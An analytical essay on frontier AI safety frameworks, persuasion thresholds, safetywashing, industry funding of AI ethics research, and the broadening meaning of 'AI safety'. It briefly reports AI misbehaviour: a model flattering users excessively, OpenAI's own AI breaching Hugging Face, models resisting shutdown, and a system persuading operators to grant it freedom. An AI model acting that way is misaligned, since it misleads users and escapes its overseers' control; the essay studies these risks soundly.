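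Anthropic drew similar lines in the Responsible Scaling Policy it used in 2025. It set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not for bias. It kept cyber operations under investigation and wrote that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since promised to publish "Risk Reports" and, under certain conditions, to seek outside review of them, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

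Even where a threshold exists, the developer decides what to do about it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind mentions only an "appropriate governance function", and the GovAI review criticizes it for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Both companies may also take competitors into account. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

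So neither a bias researcher nor a loss-of-control specialist has a veto, but the specialist can at least cite a written rule that covers some of the relevant dangers.

### Persuasion moves in and out

Persuasion is a useful test case because both communities care about it. Ethics researchers study manipulative products and propaganda, and catastrophic-risk researchers worry that a system could persuade its operators to give it more freedom.

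In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, so on paper, persuasion could block a launch. The highest persuasion level was for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion, the highest rating that permitted release. The card also included test results on stereotypes and fairness, but these had no rating that could block a release.

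OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided about the new version as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories and greater emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication.

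In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly calls for a response from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it. His objection has force because OpenAI had just created the research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria. It put five capabilities there, including nuclear weapons, and left persuasion out. The difficulty of measuring persuasion can't explain the omission, so OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion could not contribute to harm on that scale or that its other policies were enough.

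Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, when it added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. Under the current version, Google can't externally release a model that reaches this level until its reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

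Google DeepMind's release rules now include manipulation, but they define it more narrowly than ethics researchers usually do, so the term has lost some of its critical meaning. The company treats manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a hostile actor exploits the model, and the expected harm has to be severe in scale. A companion app whose owner tunes it to keep lonely people talking would probably not qualify, although it manipulates its users in the ordinary sense.

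Google did change its methods, however. In March 2026 Google DeepMind described research in which it measured people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a condition without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. It then measured their attitudes again and tested their behaviour. This is a study of human interaction, a kind of evaluation that Weidinger's team at the same company found to be scarce in 2023. By the four-part test, Google also gave the harm some provisional authority over release, though it has not announced that manipulation has delayed a model.

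By 2026 the contrast with OpenAI had shrunk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but sets tiers of increasing danger only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, in nearly the same words as Google, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

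OpenAI still regards the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It seems to have brought manipulation back into its published policies to comply with the law, which is the stated purpose of the new document. The language has changed with little change in method so far, although OpenAI says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk of manipulation.

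### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

A company could set a threshold and then not act on it, so it matters whether companies follow through. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked OpenAI's work on stronger safeguards throughout training to that finding and to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI.

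OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Google restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's cyber abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*.

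These costly decisions concerned cyberattacks and containment. In the best-known cases where developers acted on the harms that ethics researchers study, they did so after release. Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people in February 2024, after users published historically absurd pictures such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. In April 2025, about two weeks after it removed persuasion from its framework, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block future launches.

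The ChatGPT case counts against a simple story of co-optation, because OpenAI changed a decision in response to a finding about how a model treats ordinary users, and also promised a change in authority. But it also shows that such changes tend to follow public embarrassment. OpenAI acted after the embarrassment, although some of its own testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

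System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, show a similar imbalance but complicate the idea that ordinary harms are "only reported". Google released a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its contents list has separate subsections for biological and other weapons, covering threat modelling, each capability level and independent outside testing.

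In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz notes that Google's shorter model card says only that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google therefore seems to have launch requirements outside the frontier framework, and a model that failed a test of ordinary content safety could presumably be held back. But the phrase doesn't reveal what the thresholds are or how close the model came to missing them, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests could actually block a launch. Mowshowitz also complains that he often couldn't tell what a score in the safety report meant, and that Google switched between earlier models as the comparison so that the new one always came out ahead.

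### "This is what the critics asked for"

A developer could answer that critics asked for this. Lazar and Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach, and Weidinger's team wanted companies to study people as well as models. If critics call it co-optation whenever a company takes their advice, the company has no good way to respond and may decide to stop listening.

The reply is right about methods. Google used its experiments on manipulation to answer a question that it could not have answered with any automated benchmark, and it would be unreasonable to count them against the company. Critics can also use a developer's public language as leverage. Once a developer has said that context determines harm, a journalist or regulator can ask why it tested a hiring tool without studying any recruiters.

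The reply is weaker on who has authority over development. Weidinger's team asked for more evaluations and for those evaluations to have real consequences, and critics outside the companies generally want a say over what gets built. A developer that supplies the research but doesn't let it have consequences has granted only the easier part of the request.

A better defence is that the developers don't present their release frameworks as sociotechnical. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both write that their frameworks deal with severe harm and that other policies deal with the rest. A company that openly limits a document's scope isn't using that document for ethics washing. To support the charge, a critic would need evidence that the company used its ethics work to gain something, such as by citing its bias research to persuade legislators that they need not regulate bias. The frameworks show which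 harms count least in release decisions, but that isn't evidence that anyone has been misled.

There is also a serious argument for treating the harms differently, because a developer can correct a biased model next month but can't recall the instructions for a biological weapon. It makes sense to put the strictest checks before release where mistakes are permanent. Ethics researchers can reply that the correction doesn't reach people who have already been turned down for a job or a loan, so the harm to them is often permanent too. That seems a good reason to give some ordinary harms their own threshold, especially in hiring, credit and policing, but less clearly a reason to give them the same threshold as weapons.

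### Safetywashing

Catastrophic-risk researchers have the same fear about the word "safety". They use the term "safetywashing" for when a company presents work as progress on safety even though it does little to prevent the disasters that made safety seem urgent. The steps are much the same. Warnings about extinction make people take the word seriously, a company sets up a safety team, and the team ends up focusing on whatever it can most easily measure, such as how often a chatbot refuses a rude request. The company then looks responsible while it continues to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

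Researchers led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety tested part of this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ran dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model. Then they checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on benchmarks that the field regarded as measures of safety. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. Scores on TruthfulQA, which was meant to measure whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods, depended largely on the model's general capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and report an improvement in safety without doing any safety research.

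The models in that study are now old, and a correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since a more capable medical model may be safer for patients. But such a benchmark can't show whether safety research is keeping up with capability. Kou and colleagues describe the same problem in papers about social benefits that offer performance figures as evidence for claims the figures can't support.

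OpenAI's record on cyber risk does fairly well on the four-part test, since training runs stopped and a model stayed in the laboratory. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company paused a significant part of its work on Astra, though apparently not all of it, and began rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is not the same as finding that it has, although OpenAI had written in May that it sometimes treats the two alike out of caution. The changes announced so far make the safeguards stricter. A suspicious reader would still worry, because the company can change the threshold that is supposed to restrain it, and catastrophic-risk researchers have as little power to prevent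 that as ethics researchers do.

Some people in the field would rather give up the contested term "AI safety". A researcher who thinks extinction is far-fetched and works on medical errors or sexist chatbots is also making AI safer, and has every right to say so. The narrower term "existential safety", which ARCHES used in 2020, would let both that researcher and those working on extinction risk describe their work honestly. Companies would also find it harder to use the term for a content filter.

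## How money, jobs and access could shape critical research

A developer can also influence its critics without telling them what to study, by paying them, hiring them or letting them see how its products work. Because these researchers benefit and may do excellent work, this form of co-optation is harder to spot than borrowed vocabulary.

| Channel | What the researcher receives | What the developer gains | How the questions could change |
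|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and sponsorship | Salaries, students, computing power, conferences | Goodwill and research it can cite | Labs that ask convenient questions grow faster |
| Employment | High pay and a chance to fix a product before launch | Expertise and a say over what its critics publish | Staff avoid topics that could hold up a paper or a promotion |
| Access to models and data | Evidence that outsiders cannot otherwise get | Control over what outsiders examine | Researchers study what the agreement covers |
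| Advisory roles | Influence, or the hope of it | Respected names attached to its decisions | Advisers stick to proposals the company might accept |

Grants can shift a field's focus even if no researcher changes their views. Suppose ten labs study hiring software and each publishes one paper a year. Five test whether the software scores people accurately, and five ask whether employers should rank applicants by machine. A company that sells the software then funds four of the accuracy labs to publish two extra papers each per year. The field now publishes 13 papers a year on accuracy and 5 on the other question, so accuracy's share has risen from 50% to 72%. Every paper may be correct, and no lab has dropped its topic, but a student entering the field will probably conclude that accuracy is the main issue.

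Tobacco companies deliberately used funding to shape research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's research council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and preferred projects such as one on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. Lawsuits later brought out documents that exposed these motives. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies, so they don't claim that those companies set out to distort research.

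### How common industry money is

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found funding information for 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between 2015 and early 2020. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a tie to such a company.

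The 58% is less striking because the rate was the same among AI professors in general. In the same sample, 48 of 83 AI professors had received company funding. Companies were funding AI research of all kinds, and there is no sign in these numbers that they singled out ethicists. Another 16 ethics researchers published too little about their funding to be classified, and the broader measure counts one summer internship the same as a decade of grants.

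The same study found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite this as 59% of papers on the subject in top AI journals, but the figure comes from those 17 opinion pieces, not a survey of the field.

They examined a much larger sample of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and found that about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding, while about half acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These results don't contradict the older figure, because a professor who once won a Google award may write dozens of papers without company money. The company share also leaves out the salaries of authors who work for companies, and the data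 cover AI research in general.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could find it in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

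The paper-level figure makes ties sound more widespread than they are. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, but at that rate a paper by three randomly chosen authors would have about an even chance of including someone with a tie. The top tenth of authors also account for 79% of the support. However, the search missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors.

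They also found that ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. A company would presumably rather pay for a study of careless users than one of its own ranking algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the money changed what researchers worked on or whether companies chose researchers who already had suitable interests. The field could end up lopsided either way, as in the example of the ten labs.

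The fact that a company such as Google funded a paper does not show that its findings are wrong. Medical researchers can compare company-funded trials with independent ones, and they have repeatedly found that funded trials favour the sponsor, even when the methods are sound. Such comparisons are harder in AI ethics because two researchers rarely test the same product for the same harm. Checking a paper for mistakes also doesn't show which other papers the field would have produced with different funding.

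Conference sponsorship raises similar doubts. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) point out in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI all sponsored the 2021 meeting, and that at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), go further, arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. FAccT is at least a partial exception, because it published Young and colleagues' criticism of its sponsors and committees.

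An event at the 2020 conference in Barcelona could support either side. Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups held workshops, including one that campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Young and colleagues call the fair the conference's most successful attempt to include activists, but complain that it made Google look radical to attendees. The activists got a platform, but that alone gave them no influence over Google's products.

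### The price of access

Access to a company's data is often harder to replace than funding. A foundation can pay for a study of a chatbot, but it can't supply the company's records of what users typed or how the system failed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs, incident reports, training data and internal test results among the things that only developers have. Outsiders rely on a few released chat logs, public tests of the model, and incidents that reach the press.

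Young and colleagues describe what a researcher may have to accept in return for more access. Pymetrics sold software that tested job applicants and scored them by how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. A team from Northeastern University published an audit of the software at FAccT in 2021. Pymetrics opened its source code to the auditors, paid for the work and set the criteria. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the chief executive of Pymetrics, worked for the company, and one of the university researchers sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

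The auditors checked the software against an American guideline called the four-fifths rule, which compares how often different groups pass a selection test. If 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must. The software met the standard, but software can treat men and women alike and still favour people who resemble the current staff in ways that have nothing to do with the job. The auditors also did not challenge the company's definition of fairness. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

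The auditors disclosed the funding and the limits in their paper, and they reported that the company had no role in the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. This is speculation, but a cooperative audit that goes badly may never be published, and readers can't know how many such audits there are.

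Still, without the audit, probably no outsider would have examined the source code. The public learns more from a narrow audit with disclosed limits than from a sales brochure, provided that nobody presents the audit as a general certificate of fairness. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are critical of industry funding, concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets.

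Researchers lose more by refusing access to a company's product than by refusing its sponsorship. In 2018 a group of scholars withdrew from a privacy conference in Amsterdam because of its sponsor Palantir, a surveillance company that built a database for US immigration enforcement. Withdrawing did not deprive them of evidence, whereas a researcher who refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement may have to give up the whole study. The company will then be the only source of information about its own product.

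### Advice without power

Companies can also invite critics to join them in discussions about how AI should be developed. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice with universities and campaign groups. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a complaint from within the partnership that its nonprofit members had no power and mostly lent it legitimacy. The human rights organisation Access Now later left, saying it had found no sign that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult campaigners systematically.

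That closely matches what Selznick called formal co-optation. Access Now's resignation also shows that outsiders can withdraw their endorsement, although by then the companies had benefited from it for several years.

Advice to governments poses a different danger, because officials may not know who employs the experts they are reading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a paper on evidence and AI regulation for failing to disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. The paper's advice concerned rules that could affect those companies. The five were prominent and anyone could look up their jobs, but a legislator reading a list of university names has no particular reason to do so.

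### Google and Timnit Gebru

A company has its most direct influence over critics it employs. The best-known dispute began at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, had written a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that the models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and produce fluent prose that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

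According to Google, Gebru's team shared the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the reviewers had found the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper. Google rejected these conditions and said it accepted her resignation.

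Gebru says she never resigned. In her account, managers ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, without giving her a proper chance to respond. She offered to agree on a leaving date later if they could not settle the matter, and Google dismissed her while she was on holiday. The company cited an email in which she had told colleagues that their work on its diversity programmes achieved nothing. Members of her team said Google routinely approved papers at much less than two weeks' notice.

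Both accounts agree that managers objected to Google researchers publishing a critical paper about a technology that Google sold, and that matters more here than whether Gebru resigned. Young and colleagues call this an attempt at censorship. The managers' objection to the paper's quality may have been sincere, but FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, which makes Gebru's interpretation more plausible.

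Google didn't manage to suppress the paper. FAccT published it in a year when Google's DeepMind was a sponsor, and the dispute made it famous. The effect on other employees is much harder to measure, since there is no record of the papers people decide not to write. Young and colleagues quote a survey of 60 people involved with FAccT, in which one respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" in industrial research.

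Catastrophic-risk researchers have run into similar limits. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because he felt the company's restrictions on publishing had become too tight, though he thought some were reasonable. Earlier that year, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised in writing not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

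Researchers inside a company can still achieve things that outside critics can't. In 2020, Twitter users complained that its photo-cropping software favored white faces. The company's machine-learning ethics team tested the software and found that it moderately favored women over men and, to a lesser degree, white people over Black people. In 2021, Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped on its mobile apps. This satisfies the hardest part of the four-part test, because a finding about bias changed a product that millions of people used. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the company laid off almost the entire team.

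### Did ethics teams fare worse?

Several other companies cut or reorganised similar teams in the following two years:

- **Microsoft** laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had once had about 30 people. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that it had added staff for such work elsewhere.
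- **X**, formerly Twitter, told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide in the months after Musk's purchase.
- **Meta** broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products.
- **OpenAI** dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".
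- **OpenAI** also disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left that October.

The two sides look about equally hard hit on this list, but it can't show whether they were, because it names only the teams that journalists noticed and doesn't say how many people stayed. The cuts at Microsoft and Twitter came during mass layoffs that hit many other departments. Moving ethics staff into a product group could finally let them influence the product, or it could leave nobody with time for ethics any more, and outsiders would see the same announcement in both cases.

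Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing before release. Work on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly from universities, and Strauss and colleagues even write that only academics now pay attention to it.

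That claim is probably too strong. They left out system cards, where companies publish many of their bias tests, and they mention sociotechnical work by Google DeepMind as an exception. Some of the areas they consider neglected also got little attention from universities. A keyword search for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion matched 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers.

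The growth of alignment research may not be a success for catastrophic-risk researchers either. Alignment techniques also make a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell, so companies have good commercial reasons to pay for them. They have much less commercial reason to fund work on whether a model would resist shutdown.

Ethics research seems to have lost ground inside the leading companies, at least in what they publish, but the evidence on teams is too patchy to show which side has fared worse. The two sides may differ more in what happens to people after a cut. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of work. A bias researcher who lost a job in 2023 had fewer developers to apply to, and many of those were also cutting jobs.

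### How philanthropy built the AI safety community

Catastrophic-risk researchers could change employers so easily partly because donors had spent years building a field around them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how this happened in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and trace the four activities through which it sustains itself.

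Their example is a computer science student who worries about the ethics of her future work. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following online forums, where career advisers suggest that she work on AI risk. Forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive make the choice feel urgent. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads the community's safety research in her spare time. Prize competitions draw in people who have not yet chosen to work on AI risk, though Ahmed told the Stanford workshop that the competitions probably matter less than the other activities.

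Donors fund much of the catastrophic-risk community's work. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects. The fund closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community is still thriving, so it didn't depend on that one donor, though a field with few large donors is vulnerable to losing one.

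Academic fields also recruit students, hand out prizes and decide whose work to take seriously, so none of this is sinister in itself. But the AI safety community built much of its own system outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed researchers from some of academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from 2026, reports on a survey that asked 17 prominent people in the field about its mistakes. Two of the main complaints were insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Daniel Filan, one of the respondents, remarked that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong.

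His comparison applies to employment as well as ideas. Many catastrophic-risk researchers work for the companies whose systems they fear, so a developer can influence them through salaries and access, just as it can a bias researcher. Philanthropic money gives some of them an alternative, but it also favors certain views, because donors naturally support people who already share their priorities.

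Some ethics scholars expect to lose out in a merger. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, draws on Ahmed's work to argue that a "well-funded, well-connected group" increasingly sets the terms of the debate. He expects that once everyone works under the heading of safe AI, campaigners will be left to argue about audits and reporting requirements, and will find it harder to ask whether companies should collect so much data or have so much power over workers.

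Suppose a foundation that has long supported catastrophic-risk research opens a joint grant programme and recruits reviewers from the people it knows. They are comfortable with a proposal to measure whether a hiring model makes more errors for women, because it resembles the evaluations they already fund, but they see a proposal to help warehouse workers bargain over surveillance as political. The first team gets the grant, and in the next round the second team proposes a benchmark instead. The programme would then be funding ethics research, but only the kind that suited its original community.

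The argument is plausible, though Chen's main example only partly supports it. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which adopted the language of safety, but he acknowledges that it covered housing, work and education as well as advanced models. Ethics researchers have wealthy backers too. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have sponsored FAccT, and Gebru started an independent research institute in 2021 with $3.7 million, mostly from foundations. Neither community can match the industry's money. One network of political campaign groups opposed to strict regulation has reported raising more than $75 million.

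According to Valenzuela and Harding, Ahmed suggested at Stanford that ethics researchers could learn from how the AI safety community recruits and organises people. Ethics researchers would have more bargaining power if they had their own career advice, fellowships and prizes. In a joint programme, they would also need a share of the seats on the panel that chooses the projects.

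## How a broader meaning of safety could weaken work on loss of control

Seats on a joint panel would do little to reassure people who worry about loss of control, because they fear dilution. The word covers three different problems. Suppose a foundation sets up an "AI safety" fund because its trustees fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI. Over ten years, the fund comes to support research on every kind of AI harm.

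The term "AI safety" may lose its meaning, so that new trustees who read it in the founding documents think of chatbots that give bad medical advice, and applicants no longer have a short name for the original worry. Even if everyone remembers what the term meant, work on loss of control may drop from most of the budget to a tenth of it. The fund may also mistake progress on easier problems for progress on loss of control, and its trustees may conclude that the danger they feared is receding because chatbots give better medical advice.

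Any of these problems can occur without the others. The word "safety" could become too vague to be useful even while spending on loss-of-control research doubles. False progress can do damage even if no funding moves elsewhere, because people who think a problem is nearly solved stop looking for solutions.

### How "AI safety" came to mean so much

David Krueger, who wants his colleagues to learn from ethics researchers, says his community got its broad name around 2015, when people who feared human extinction adopted the term "AI safety". He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with familiar engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

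His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field an engineering agenda. One of the five problems that Roytburg and Miller list from it is how a system copes with conditions that its training data did not cover. A car company whose software was trained only on dry roads has this problem when it snows, whether or not its engineers worry about human extinction.

Krueger says the strategy seems to have partly worked, but that it let people join the field without sharing the worry behind it. When he became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, his counterpart, Yarin Gal, called his own work "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". Krueger says people had popularised the longer name to fight this kind of dilution. He and Andrew Critch had used it in ARCHES in 2020.

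The new term, "existential safety", is also ambiguous. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) explains that Critch uses "existential risk" to mean extinction, whereas Bostrom also includes outcomes as bad as extinction that people survive. A future in which humans lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule could therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but not by Critch's. So a term meant to protect work on loss of control may exclude some forms of lost control. Critch also expected both safety and ethics research to contribute to existential safety, so he did not coin the term to keep ethicists out.

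The meaning of "AI alignment" changed in a similar way. Krueger remembers people using it for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from turning on humanity, but industry researchers now also use it for making a chatbot more helpful. He recently met someone who claimed to work on alignment but not on "crazy" safety, and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. Others in the community dispute parts of this history, including whether "alignment" began as a new name for existential safety.

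This is one participant's recollection, and he may be wrong about why people chose the word, but he is blaming his own side. If he is right, catastrophic-risk researchers broadened the meaning of "AI safety" themselves, and benefited from it, years before the calls for a sociotechnical approach.

### The argument over the name in 2024

The meaning of "AI safety" became a public issue in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini produced absurd historical pictures. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quotes several people who wanted to keep the term narrow. Yudkowsky argued that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending software fair are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with extinction, thought people should name the specific danger they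 meant, such as deepfakes.

Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion purposeful and said it helped people who are "obsessed with the DEI stuff". Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were trying to broaden every term for work on preventing extinction in order to end that work. Neither is quoted as giving evidence that this was deliberate, and Krueger's history counts against it, because his own community had reasons to want a broad word.

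Albergotti, who also wanted a narrower term, compared AI safety with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, which isn't expected to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions as well. But the comparison only works because other agencies deal with discrimination and pollution. If a government narrowed "AI safety" to weapons and loss of control without giving anyone else the job of policing biased lending software, borrowers would be worse off.

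A concern could also lose political support because of what it shares a name with, which would be a different kind of dilution. A person who had attended a meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti that the public might come to associate all AI safety work, including uncontroversial work on biological weapons, with what conservatives call "woke AI". This worry became harder to dismiss once governments started renaming their safety institutes.

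Alondra Nelson rejected the premise that the meaning of safety had been broadened. She told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms from the start and had always defined safety broadly. In her view, Britain had tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems, while American policy kept the broad meaning. That meaning, she said, included teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

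### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain the broader meaning of "safety" without claiming that anyone broadened it deliberately. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that words for harm tend to expand in meaning. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term then crept horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending threats online, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act or one that nobody intended.

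Measuring creep requires a baseline definition, and Fearnley and Habli take theirs from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial control systems. Engineers in this field call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition because recognised standards rely on it, engineers broadly agree on what it means, and many researchers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science.

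From that starting point, "safety" has crept horizontally to include biased hiring and lending, propaganda that undermines democracy, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. It has crept vertically to include chatbots that leave their users anxious and social media feeds that make people unhappy. Fearnley and Habli also see vertical creep in European law, which bans some manipulative AI systems that cause psychological harm.

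They think the technology itself drives much of this broadening. AI systems can befriend lonely teenagers and rank a million job applicants. The control system of an old nuclear power station did only a few well-understood things on a fenced site, so engineers didn't need a concept of safety that covered such activities.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good overall, but they describe two benefits. Assessors who look for more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how those harms interact. A broad concept also pushes developers to specify which harms they mean, especially when they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a hospital buying software to decide which patients to see first might once have asked only whether the software would miss heart attacks. Under the broader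 concept, the hospital would also ask whether the software makes some groups of patients wait longer, and the developer would have to defend any trade-off between the two.

The field has become quarrelsome and may have taken on more than it can handle. After the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops being useful. They also think mixing safety with other desirable qualities makes it harder to see what a benchmark should measure, which helps companies that engage in safetywashing.

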